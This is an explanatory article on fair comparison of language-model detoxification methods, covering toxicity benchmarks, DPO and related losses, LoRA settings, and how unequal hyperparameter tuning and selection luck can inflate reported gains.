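# Fair comparison of language-model detoxification methods: training data, hyperparameters, LoRA settings and stopping rules

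## What is compared when two detoxification methods are compared?

Detoxification is any change to a language model, its training data or its decoding (the step at which it picks the next word) that makes its output less toxic. Language models learn from web text, which contains insults, slurs and threats, and they reproduce some of these. A typical detoxification paper presents one new method and a table in which that method scores better than several baselines, meaning existing methods and the unchanged model. The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully the baselines were trained, and papers usually give those details in an appendix.

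### Measuring toxic output

The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected 100,000 English sentences from the web, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model continues every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The repetition matters because the model samples its words at random and may produce toxic text only one time in ten. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this literature still uses, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the nontoxic ones. This behavior is called toxic degeneration. Several later papers use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that reliably lead models to produce toxic text.

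The classifier is normally Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that readers would probably leave the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers, so the same text can get different scores in different years. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some researchers use Detoxify, an open-source classifier, instead.

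Toxicity alone is not enough to compare methods, because a model that produced only commas would score perfectly. Papers therefore also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

### The families of method

The simplest approach is to continue training the model on clean text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on nontoxic web documents, and the 48% fell to 23%. Later tables list this method as DAPT, for domain-adaptive pretraining.

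Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. Its data are triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y_w$ and a rejected continuation $y_l$. The version that detoxification papers mostly use is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began with a standard objective from reinforcement learning: maximize a reward $r$, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (KL divergence measures how far the changed model's predictions have moved from the original's.) The best model under that objective has a known form, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in reward into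 the probability that a person prefers one text to another. The one term that is too expensive to compute cancels, which leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text, with both probabilities measured against those of the original model.

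In the objective, a larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the original model more strongly, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it that way. But *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) says that a higher $\beta$ gives "more aggressive preference gradients", which sounds like the opposite. Both descriptions are right, but at different points in the run. The push that a pair exerts on the model is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has already moved in the desired direction. At the start, $m$ is zero, and this factor is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 0.5$. By $m = 10$, it has dropped to about 0.027 and 0.003. The larger $\beta$ therefore pushes harder at first but weakens much sooner, and tends to leave the model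 nearer to where it began.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to reduce toxicity. They made 24,576 preference pairs with Wikipedia sentences as prompts. In each pair, the preferred text is GPT-2's most likely continuation and the rejected text is a deliberately toxic one. Several later papers reuse these pairs.

Representation-based training also changes the weights, but its loss depends on the model's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes for each token) as well as its output probabilities. REPO, the method of Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, attaches a small network called a discriminator, which predicts from each token's hidden state whether the token belongs to a toxic or a nontoxic continuation. REPO trains the language model to produce hidden states that the discriminator can't use to distinguish the two kinds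 of text. A second loss term penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the nontoxic text, and a weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

Weight editing involves no gradient training. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, ProFS, which runs the model on matched toxic and nontoxic sentences and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. ProFS takes the average direction of ordinary text out of the result, finds the few directions along which the two sets differ most, and removes those directions from some of the weight matrices in the upper layers. When Uppaal and colleagues left the average direction in, toxicity fell much further, but perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and GPT-2 produced gibberish.

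Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues subtracted a "toxic" vector in the last layer. *DeStein* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the average difference between nontoxic and toxic hidden states, computed separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer that pass information between tokens). It applies the vector more strongly in heads where a simple classifier separates toxic from nontoxic text well. A single number sets the overall strength, which was 0.38 in the experiments on GPT-2 Large.

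Other methods use auxiliary models at decoding time. DExperts runs two additional models, one tuned on clean text and one on toxic text, and shifts the main model's next-token scores toward those of the clean model and away from those of the toxic one. GeDi uses a smaller model to judge whether each candidate token leads toward toxic text. The auxiliary models slow down every use of the main model. Li and colleagues found that generating 100 short continuations took 21.2 seconds with DExperts, compared with 6.1 seconds for the main model alone and 7.0 seconds with DeStein.

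The last family of methods cleans the training corpus. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model rewrite toxic passages while a small model, trained on hate speech, flagged the tokens to suppress. They sampled several rewrites, kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning, and fine-tuned the target model on the result. According to the abstract, this reduced GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. In the paper's table, however, the unchanged GPT2-XL scores 0.54, and 0.42 is the score of two rival methods.

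### Training terms

Most of these methods involve gradient training, if only for an auxiliary model. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. The batch size is the number of examples in each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. These are hyperparameters, which researchers choose before training instead of having the model learn them from the data. To choose them, or to decide when to stop training, researchers use a validation set of examples that the model never trains on. Early stopping means ending the run when the score on that set stops improving, and patience is the number of checks without improvement allowed before stopping. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with a learning rate of one millionth, a batch size of 4, $\beta = 0.1$ and a patience of 10. Their run ended after roughly 6,000 pairs, about a quarter of one epoch.

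For larger models, researchers often train a small add-on and leave the full set of weights alone. The common technique is low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about a million. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. The fraction $\alpha/r$ is the LoRA scaling factor, and its $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in REPO. When Uppaal and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO, they used a rank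 of 64 and an $\alpha$ of 16, so the layer added a quarter of $BAx$. Every LoRA baseline has settings for the rank, the scaling factor and the choice of layers, and all three affect how much the model can change.

### Finished models and the methods behind them

Each row in a results table is labeled with a method, but its scores come from one finished model, or one model plus its decoding machinery. Those scores depend on the method and also on the data, the learning rate, the strength setting, the stopping point, and how the text was generated and scored.

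Reported results for the same detoxification method can differ widely. In Li and colleagues' table, DExperts reduces the probability of toxic output on GPT2-large from 0.567 to 0.089. Shao and colleagues report a drop from 0.54 to 0.48 on GPT2-XL. The two tables use different models, prompts and classifiers, so they do not contradict each other, but readers who had seen only one table would have a very different opinion of DExperts depending on which one it was.

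DPO results can be compared more closely because three groups have each trained GPT-2 medium on pairs from the same dataset and tested it on the same challenge prompts.

| DPO run | Pairs | $\beta$ | End of training | Classifier | Toxicity before and after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 24,576 | 0.1 | early stopping, patience 10 | Perspective | 0.453 → 0.208 | 54% |
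| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | 24,576 | 0.5 | 10 epochs | Perspective | 0.513 → 0.224 | 56% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.1 | early stopping, patience 10 | Detoxify | 48.00% → 36.36% | 24% |

We can't tell from the table whether DPO removes half of GPT-2's toxicity or a quarter. Uppaal and colleagues used less data and a different classifier, and either could explain their smaller drop. The two runs scored with Perspective agree well on the relative drop, which is somewhat reassuring given how differently the groups trained. But the unchanged model scores 0.453 in one paper and 0.513 in the other. Both scores were measured before any detoxification training, so the difference of 0.06 has to come from how the groups generated or scored the text.

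Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS with 500 pairs reached 26.83% on their toxicity scale, well below the 36.36% of their DPO model with 2,000 pairs. This is good evidence that ProFS does better than DPO with fewer pairs under their settings, and they fairly present it as a point about needing less data. It is weaker evidence that ProFS removes more toxicity than DPO can, because 2,000 pairs may not have been enough to show DPO at its best. Lee and colleagues' DPO run went through about 6,000 pairs before the validation loss levelled off.

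### Three questions under one heading

"Method A is better than method B" can be an answer to at least three questions.

A comparison meant to explain why a method works changes a single component, such as the loss, and keeps the starting model, data, learning rate, batch size, number of updates and scoring the same. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did this within their own method, REPO. When they replaced its two-layer discriminator with a one-layer version and changed nothing else, toxicity on the challenge prompts rose from 0.191 to 0.240 on GPT-2 small. The discriminator is the natural explanation, though run-to-run noise could also account for the difference. The result holds at those settings but may not hold at others.

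This kind of control is harder to apply when the methods are less alike. ProFS has no learning rate to match, and DeStein's setting of 0.38 has no equivalent in DPO. DPO and REPO both have a learning rate, but their losses produce gradients of different sizes and directions, so the same value may not change the two models by the same amount.

A researcher choosing a method for serious use cares more about which one is best when each is well tuned. Hyperparameter values must then be allowed to differ between methods, because the best learning rate for one loss may be poor for another. Each method must have the same tuning budget, measured by the number of configurations tried or the amount of compute used. The validation data and the rule for choosing the best configuration must also be the same for every method.

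A user who will download the code, run it once and keep the result needs to know which method works best out of the box. For this comparison, every method, including the new one, must run untuned, with default settings that its developers fixed before seeing the task. Rafailov and colleagues make this type of claim when they say that DPO removes the need for significant hyperparameter tuning.

Published comparisons often mix these questions, usually with no sign that the researchers meant to. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say, about the fairness of their baselines, that they ran DPO and NPO, a related preference method, with standard hyperparameters from the original papers and checked that their implementations matched reported performance. That is an out-of-the-box standard for those two baselines. All methods also shared the number of epochs, the batch size and the weight decay (a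 setting that pulls weights toward zero), which looks more like an all-else-fixed design. REPO was new, so it had no defaults from an earlier paper. Its learning rate ranges from 2 to 50 millionths across the three models they tested, and its $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5. DPO's settings also vary between models, so this variation doesn't prove unequal treatment. But if REPO's values came from a search and DPO's did not, the table compares a tuned method with an untuned one, which answers none of the three questions.

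The ranking of two methods can easily depend on whether each is tuned, run with its default settings, or run with the same settings as the other. Suppose method A reaches a toxicity of 0.18 at one learning rate and stays around 0.40 at all others, while method B reaches 0.22 over a tenfold range. If both are tuned enough, A gives lower toxicity. With default settings, B probably does, unless A's default happens to be the one good learning rate and that rate also works on the user's model. If both methods are run with the same settings, the result depends on which learning rate the experimenter picked.

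## How can uneven tuning produce a gain that is not real?

Suppose two detoxification methods are equally good. Across their plausible configurations, both have the same mean toxicity score, with a standard deviation of 2 points (0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale). A researcher runs the baseline once, at an effectively random configuration, then runs the new method at 16 configurations and reports the lowest score. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so the new method appears about 3.5 points less toxic than the baseline.

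| Configurations tried | Expected best, in standard deviations from the mean | Apparent advantage over a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 points |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few tries, so even an informal search over a handful of learning rates matters. The false gain also appears 94% of the time, because all 17 runs are equally likely to have the lowest score and 16 of them belong to the new method.

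Developers usually try more configurations of a new method than the grid in the appendix lists, because they also test several versions of the loss and keep what scores well. Baselines usually come from a finished code repository and get none of this extra tuning.

### Better settings and good luck

The 3.5 points can have two causes. Some configurations really are better than others, and a search finds them. Scores also vary by chance, because training and text generation are random and the test prompts are a sample. The lowest of 16 scores therefore tends to come from a configuration that is both good and lucky.

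Call the standard deviation due to settings $\sigma_s$ and the one due to luck $\sigma_e$. If both are normal and independent, the overall variance is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$, and the share of the gap that comes from better settings is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_s = 1.6$ and $\sigma_e = 1.2$, the overall standard deviation is still 2, and the share is 64%. About 2.3 of the 3.5 points then come from better settings, and the other 1.3 come from luck. If the researcher reruns the chosen configuration with new seeds and prompts, the expected gap shrinks to 2.3 points.

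That remaining gap is reproducible, but it still isn't evidence for the new method, because the baseline would have improved by the same 2.3 points with the same search. Averaging over several seeds, as many papers do, reduces noise between runs, but it doesn't correct for an untuned baseline, even when the error bars are tiny.

Choosing the configuration on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another also helps only partly. It removes the luck that came from the prompts but not the luck in the training run, which may have made the chosen model really less toxic than the other candidates. Someone who downloads the weights gets that benefit, but someone who retrains with the same method should not expect it.

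### The best score after n trials

*Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to report how results depend on the amount of tuning. Researchers who tune by random search already have a validation score for each configuration. From these scores, the method estimates the expected best score after $n$ trials, for every $n$ up to the number of configurations tried, with no extra training.

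Take a score where higher is better. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are at most $v$, and for independent trials this has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all $n$ fall strictly below $v$ leaves the probability that the best is exactly $v$. The estimator replaces these probabilities with the fractions in the observed list, $\hat{P}$, and averages:

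$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

For toxicity, where lower is better, the inequalities reverse. Suppose five configurations scored 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 points. With one trial, the expected score is the average, 22. With two trials, the chance of drawing the 18 is $1 - (4/5)^2 = 0.36$, and the expected best score is 20.2. With five trials, the expected best is 18.8. It stays above 18 because the formula assumes sampling with replacement, so five trials can still miss the best configuration.

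The estimator does not assume normality, which is useful because real searches often include a few learning rates that ruin the model. It requires the configurations to be independent random draws, so it doesn't apply directly to a hand-guided search.

Two such curves, one for each method, can cross. In the previous section's example, method A reaches 0.18 at one learning rate and stays at 0.40 elsewhere, while method B reaches 0.22 over a wide range. If A's good region makes up a tenth of the search range and B reaches 0.22 throughout it, B has the lower expected toxicity for up to 16 trials, and A has the lower expected toxicity from the 17th trial onward.

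Card and colleagues found crossings like this in real comparisons. They sorted film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment, running 50 random trials each of logistic regression on word counts and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network was better after that. They also revisited an earlier finding that ELMo, a 2018 system that turns words into context-dependent vectors, works better when kept fixed than when fine-tuned for the task. They reached the same conclusion for computing budgets between roughly six hours and a day. With ten days, fine-tuning was better, and with less than two hours, an older and simpler set of word vectors beat both.

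A claim that one method beats another is incomplete unless it states the tuning budget. Few papers gave enough detail to determine it. Card and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a large 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported everything on their list of recommended details.

The curve is built from noisy validation scores, so the expected best score still partly reflects luck. Comparing two methods at the same $n$ gives them the same number of tuning trials, but an unbiased estimate of how well either one works still requires fresh data.

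### The winner's curse

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how far luck can distort a reported score. The candidate that scores highest on a finite test has probably been lucky, so its score overstates how well it will do on new data. This is called the winner's curse. They studied searches over prompts and small programs built around a language model, without training the model, but the same statistics apply to choosing the best of several trained models.

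In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared two systems whose candidates all had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%. System B always had 3 candidates, and system A had between 3 and 50. Every candidate answered the same 500 questions, so the random error in each score was about 2 points, as in the example above. The researchers used the highest candidate score as each system's reported result and repeated the comparison 2,000 times for each size of A.

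| Candidates in system A | Overstatement of A's accuracy | How often A beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% |

The last column follows almost exactly from the number of candidates. A has 50 of the 53 equally good candidates, so the top scorer is A's with probability 50/53, or 94.3%. Ties explain the small shortfall. When the two systems answered different questions, the one with more candidates won less often, between 71% and 88% of the time in six pairings. Presumably, an easy set of questions raises the scores of all of one system's candidates together, which adds noise unrelated to the search.

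Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called SIREN, which freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search. It then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the simulation, SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the truth for every size of A. It also never declared a false winner, but it declares a winner only when two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, which is a much stricter test than checking which of two numbers is larger.

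Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts for eleven open-weight models, on mathematics and law questions, with two search tools and four budgets. The winner's reported score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tool. Most of this gap probably comes from how the reference is defined rather than from luck. The reference describes a rule that picks a candidate from the shortlist at random, with only a slight preference for better ones. A candidate that is 10 points more accurate gets about 11% more weight, so the best candidate should beat this rule even on fresh questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared each rule with its own performance on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

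So the winner's curse was large in the simulation but negligible in practice, probably because the real shortlists had at most ten candidates of differing quality and the evaluation pools had more than 1,100 questions. The usual challenge set in detoxification is about as large, at 1,199 prompts, so luck in the choice of prompts may be a minor worry there too. But a prompt search has no training seed, so these experiments can't show how much luck comes from retraining. They also don't measure the other half of the problem, which is how much an untuned baseline would gain from better settings.

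### Search ranges

Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair search, because researchers still choose which values to try. Cooper and colleagues made this point formally in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021). Their example involves optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. An earlier study had drawn a broad conclusion about "adaptive" optimizers such as Adam from experiments on a standard image-recognition task. Adam has a small constant, $\epsilon$, that most people leave at its default. When $\epsilon$ is large enough, Adam's update becomes nearly the same as that of a simpler optimizer, Heavy Ball. Cooper and colleagues therefore knew before running any experiments that searching larger values of $\epsilon$ would let Adam at least match Heavy Ball. A search over learning rates alone could miss this even with a thousand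 trials.

This problem is called hyperparameter deception, and it can be modeled with a demon borrowed from Descartes. The demon runs as many honest, reproducible searches as it likes, then shows the reader only those that support the conclusion it wants. Roughly, a reader is safe if the procedure for drawing conclusions accepts a claim only when the demon could not have used the same freedom to support the opposite claim. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a later restatement, says that such a procedure always exists, though finding an efficient one depends on the task. The practical advice is to state how the search ranges were chosen and to treat that choice as part of the experiment.

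In preference training, too, a search that varies DPO's learning rate but fixes $\beta$ at 0.1 may miss DPO's best result, however many learning rates it includes.

### What remains after tuning the baselines

The arithmetic shows that uneven tuning can create an apparent gain. Testing whether it has done so in published work requires tuning the older methods properly and repeating the comparison.

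In 2018, Melis and colleagues ran a large automated hyperparameter search on standard LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before transformers. The tuned LSTMs outperformed several newer architectures that had supposedly replaced them. Card and colleagues cite this work as evidence that heavier tuning alone can produce an improvement.

The most relevant recent case comes from preference training, where researchers have proposed many alternative losses since DPO appeared, often with a table showing that the new one is better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests eight losses in the same pipeline: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. For each base model, all training runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same preference pairs. The task was general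 instruction-following, not detoxification.

Two of the eight methods, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes before they could be compared with the others. They originally combine ordinary fine-tuning and preference training in one step, and they have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two steps and added a $\beta$ to each loss. They measured the effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, with a correction for length. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, separating the steps raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% in the same setup, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%.

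Tuning the new $\beta$ improved results further. In the main experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model, it added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Comparing ASFT without $\beta$ to a tuned DPO on that task would have shown a very large difference between the loss functions, nearly all of it due to tuning.

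For the main comparison, the grid crossed at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. It left out the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models, because their scores had been falling as the rate fell, and it used a single learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of runs, calculated from the published grids.

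| Loss | Type | Runs, 8B model | Best, 3B model | Best, 8B model | Mean of top three, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
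| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

The supposed differences between the eight losses nearly disappear in two settings. On the 3-billion model, their scores are all within about a point of one another, with standard errors of around half a point, and all are roughly double the 5.0% the model scored before preference training. On the summarization task, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of their comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

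A real gap remains on the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the losses are pairwise, which means they depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected texts. The other four are pointwise, which means they raise the preferred text's score and lower the rejected text's score separately. The pairwise losses average 5.1 points higher, and each one beats every pointwise loss. None of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four gives a larger gap. The same separation appears on Mistral 7B, a model from a different family.

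Uneven search can't easily explain this gap, because the pointwise losses had more runs on average. SimPO reached 27.7% with 7 runs, while NCA reached 23.2% with 36. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. The best score in each row can be inflated because the same benchmark was used to select the configuration and measure its performance, but the gap between the groups is just as clear in the means of the top three configurations.

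The ranking within the pairwise group is less certain. ORPO comes first by best score but last by the mean of its top three scores. A paper introducing ORPO with this table could have called it the best of eight methods, based on one configuration that did much better than its neighbors. DPO, the oldest of the pairwise losses here, is 1.4 points behind the leader, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so the difference is too small to rank them confidently.

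Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the remaining gap by what each type of loss trains the model to do. If the scores of all the texts for one prompt rise by the same amount, a pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't push the model to make that shift. A pointwise loss generally does push the model to shift the scores together. For ASFT with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, this push is proportional to $\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$, which is zero only if the first two terms add up to 1. The model then uses part of its capacity to adjust the overall level for each prompt, which doesn't help it rank good texts above bad ones.

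They tested the idea on a toy problem with very small networks and artificially raised scores on half the prompts. They tuned the learning rate for each loss and averaged over 1,000 seeds. All the losses did equally well without the artificial bias, but when it was added, pairwise losses were clearly better for networks of intermediate size. The smallest and largest networks still showed little difference. This matches the pattern on real models, where the gap is absent on the easy summarization task, hard to see on the 3-billion-parameter model and clear on the 8-billion-parameter one. However, "intermediate difficulty" has no independent definition for the real models, so it would be hard to predict where a gap should appear. Later experiments on mathematics problems are consistent with the pattern, as the two groups of losses were close on a 7-billion-parameter model and the pairwise losses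 were ahead on a 14-billion-parameter one.

In the re-evaluation, tuning removed most of the differences among the eight losses. The one that remained has a plausible cause and appears in several models. This result does not show that every published improvement is an artifact, but a gain over an untuned baseline is weak evidence until somebody has tuned the baseline. The discussion of LoRA settings below covers a similar exercise for LoRA variants.

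DPO's best $\beta$ varied 33-fold across models and tasks, which may be the most useful detail for detoxification. It was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.01 on the 3-billion model with the same data, 0.05 on summarization and 0.1 for mathematics on a 7-billion model. The DPO baselines in the previous section used 0.1 or 0.5. Those values may be fine for GPT-2 and toxic text, since the model and the task are both very different, but success in an earlier paper is not much of a reason to expect a value to work in a new setting.

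## Should every method get the same hyperparameter values or the same tuning effort?

Researchers who want to treat methods equally either give every method the same hyperparameter values or tune each one with the same effort. Identical values work when the methods share a loss and differ only in, for example, their training data. When the losses differ, as they do in most detoxification papers, equal effort is better, but the result depends on the search ranges and the number of hyperparameters each method has.

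### Identical values

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same hyperparameter values for every method, which suits its setting. It studied users fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on data that includes harmful answers. Its method, TOSS, scores each token with two reference models, one trained on harmful answers and one on useful ones, and leaves the worst tenth of the tokens out of the loss. The closest baseline, SEAL, drops whole examples. Every method used LoRA with a rank of 16 on the same layers, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 64 and two epochs. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. On one set of harmful instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's answers 87.5% of the time and the SEAL model's 68.8%.

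TOSS and SEAL minimize the same loss on different selections from the same data, so a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ means much the same thing for both. A lower rate would presumably do less damage to the model's safety and might shrink the gap between them, but this value doesn't obviously favor either.

However, the rule covers only the settings that the methods share. TOSS also needs a reference model trained on harmful answers, and SEAL has no equivalent. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained that model on 1,300 harmful examples, TOSS won 69.9% of comparisons on Llama-2 7B. With 1,000 examples it won 56.0%, and with 500 it won 43.8%, which is below SEAL's 50.3%. TOSS-Pro, which retrains the reference model on harmful examples that it finds in the user's data, won about 74% at all three sizes. So the number of harmful examples, which the identical-values rule doesn't cover, determined whether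 plain TOSS beat SEAL.

With different losses, even a shared setting stops meaning the same thing. Take DPO and NPO, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derived from DPO for data that contain only rejected texts. Write $\rho$ for the probability that the model in training gives to a rejected text, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. NPO minimizes the average, over all rejected texts, of

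$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the log-probability of a rejected text is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start of training $\rho$ is 1, so the gradient is 1 for any $\beta$. DPO's gradient for the same text starts at $\beta/2$, or 0.25 for $\beta = 0.5$. With plain gradient descent and a shared learning rate, NPO would therefore start by pushing rejected text down four times as hard. Optimizers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of a constant factor like this. The methods still differ, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities grows, while NPO's shrinks as the rejected text becomes less likely.

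A learning rate that suits one method may not suit another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, DPO appeared in popular models only after a delay in which people worked out the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". A researcher who gave DPO another method's learning rate during that delay could have followed the identical-values rule and concluded that DPO did not work.

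Similarly, developers of new pretraining optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned each optimizer rigorously and found smaller speedups, down to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They attribute part of the difference to unequal tuning and call it unfair to copy settings blindly from one optimizer to another.

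The source of the shared values also matters. If researchers tune the new method and then use its values for the baselines, the comparison favors the new method. A win for the new method is more convincing when the values come from the baseline's own paper, because they were chosen for the baseline. Readers can't tell which was done from the statement that "all methods used the same hyperparameters."

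### Equal search effort

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) worked out what equal tuning effort involves. They define an optimizer as a rule for updating the weights together with a probability distribution from which to draw its settings, so Adam with a narrow range of learning rates and Adam with a wide range count as different optimizers. They ran a random search for each optimizer on nine tasks, including image recognition and text classification, and used the estimator from *Show Your Work* to calculate the expected best result for every number of trials.

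The number of trials changed which version of Adam looked best. One version tuned only the learning rate and kept the other three settings at their published defaults, while the other tuned all four. On every classification task, the one-setting version did better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With more trials, the four-setting version overtook it on two image tasks and on film reviews. The four-setting version was still riskier, because even at the largest budgets its unlucky searches ended far below those of the one-setting version. Variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimizer, were about 20% behind one-setting Adam after a few trials and about 10% behind after many.

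Tuning more settings takes many more trials, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each setting works well in a third of its range, independently of the others, and any setting left at its default is already good. A random trial then has a 1/3 chance of finding a good configuration if it varies one setting and a 1/81 chance if it varies four. Sixteen trials will almost certainly find a good configuration with one setting, but they have only an 18% chance with four. Reaching at least an even chance takes two trials with one setting and 56 with four.

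Detoxification methods differ in the same way. DExperts has a single strength setting once its auxiliary models are trained. DPO has a learning rate and a $\beta$, and NPO usually adds a weight that balances forgetting toxic text against retaining ordinary text. Sixteen trials per method would cover the DExperts setting thoroughly but NPO's settings only sparsely. Good defaults would remove much of this imbalance, but only if they work for the model and task being tested.

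To set the search ranges, Teja S and colleagues first searched very wide ranges, kept every configuration within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those configurations. They did not count this step toward any optimizer's tuning budget, arguing that the distributions are reusable. But they fitted the distributions on largely the same tasks they then used for the comparison, so the ranges probably suit those tasks better than they would suit a new one. In the longer term, they propose that anyone who introduces an optimizer should also publish a distribution to search, which would be just as useful for detoxification methods.

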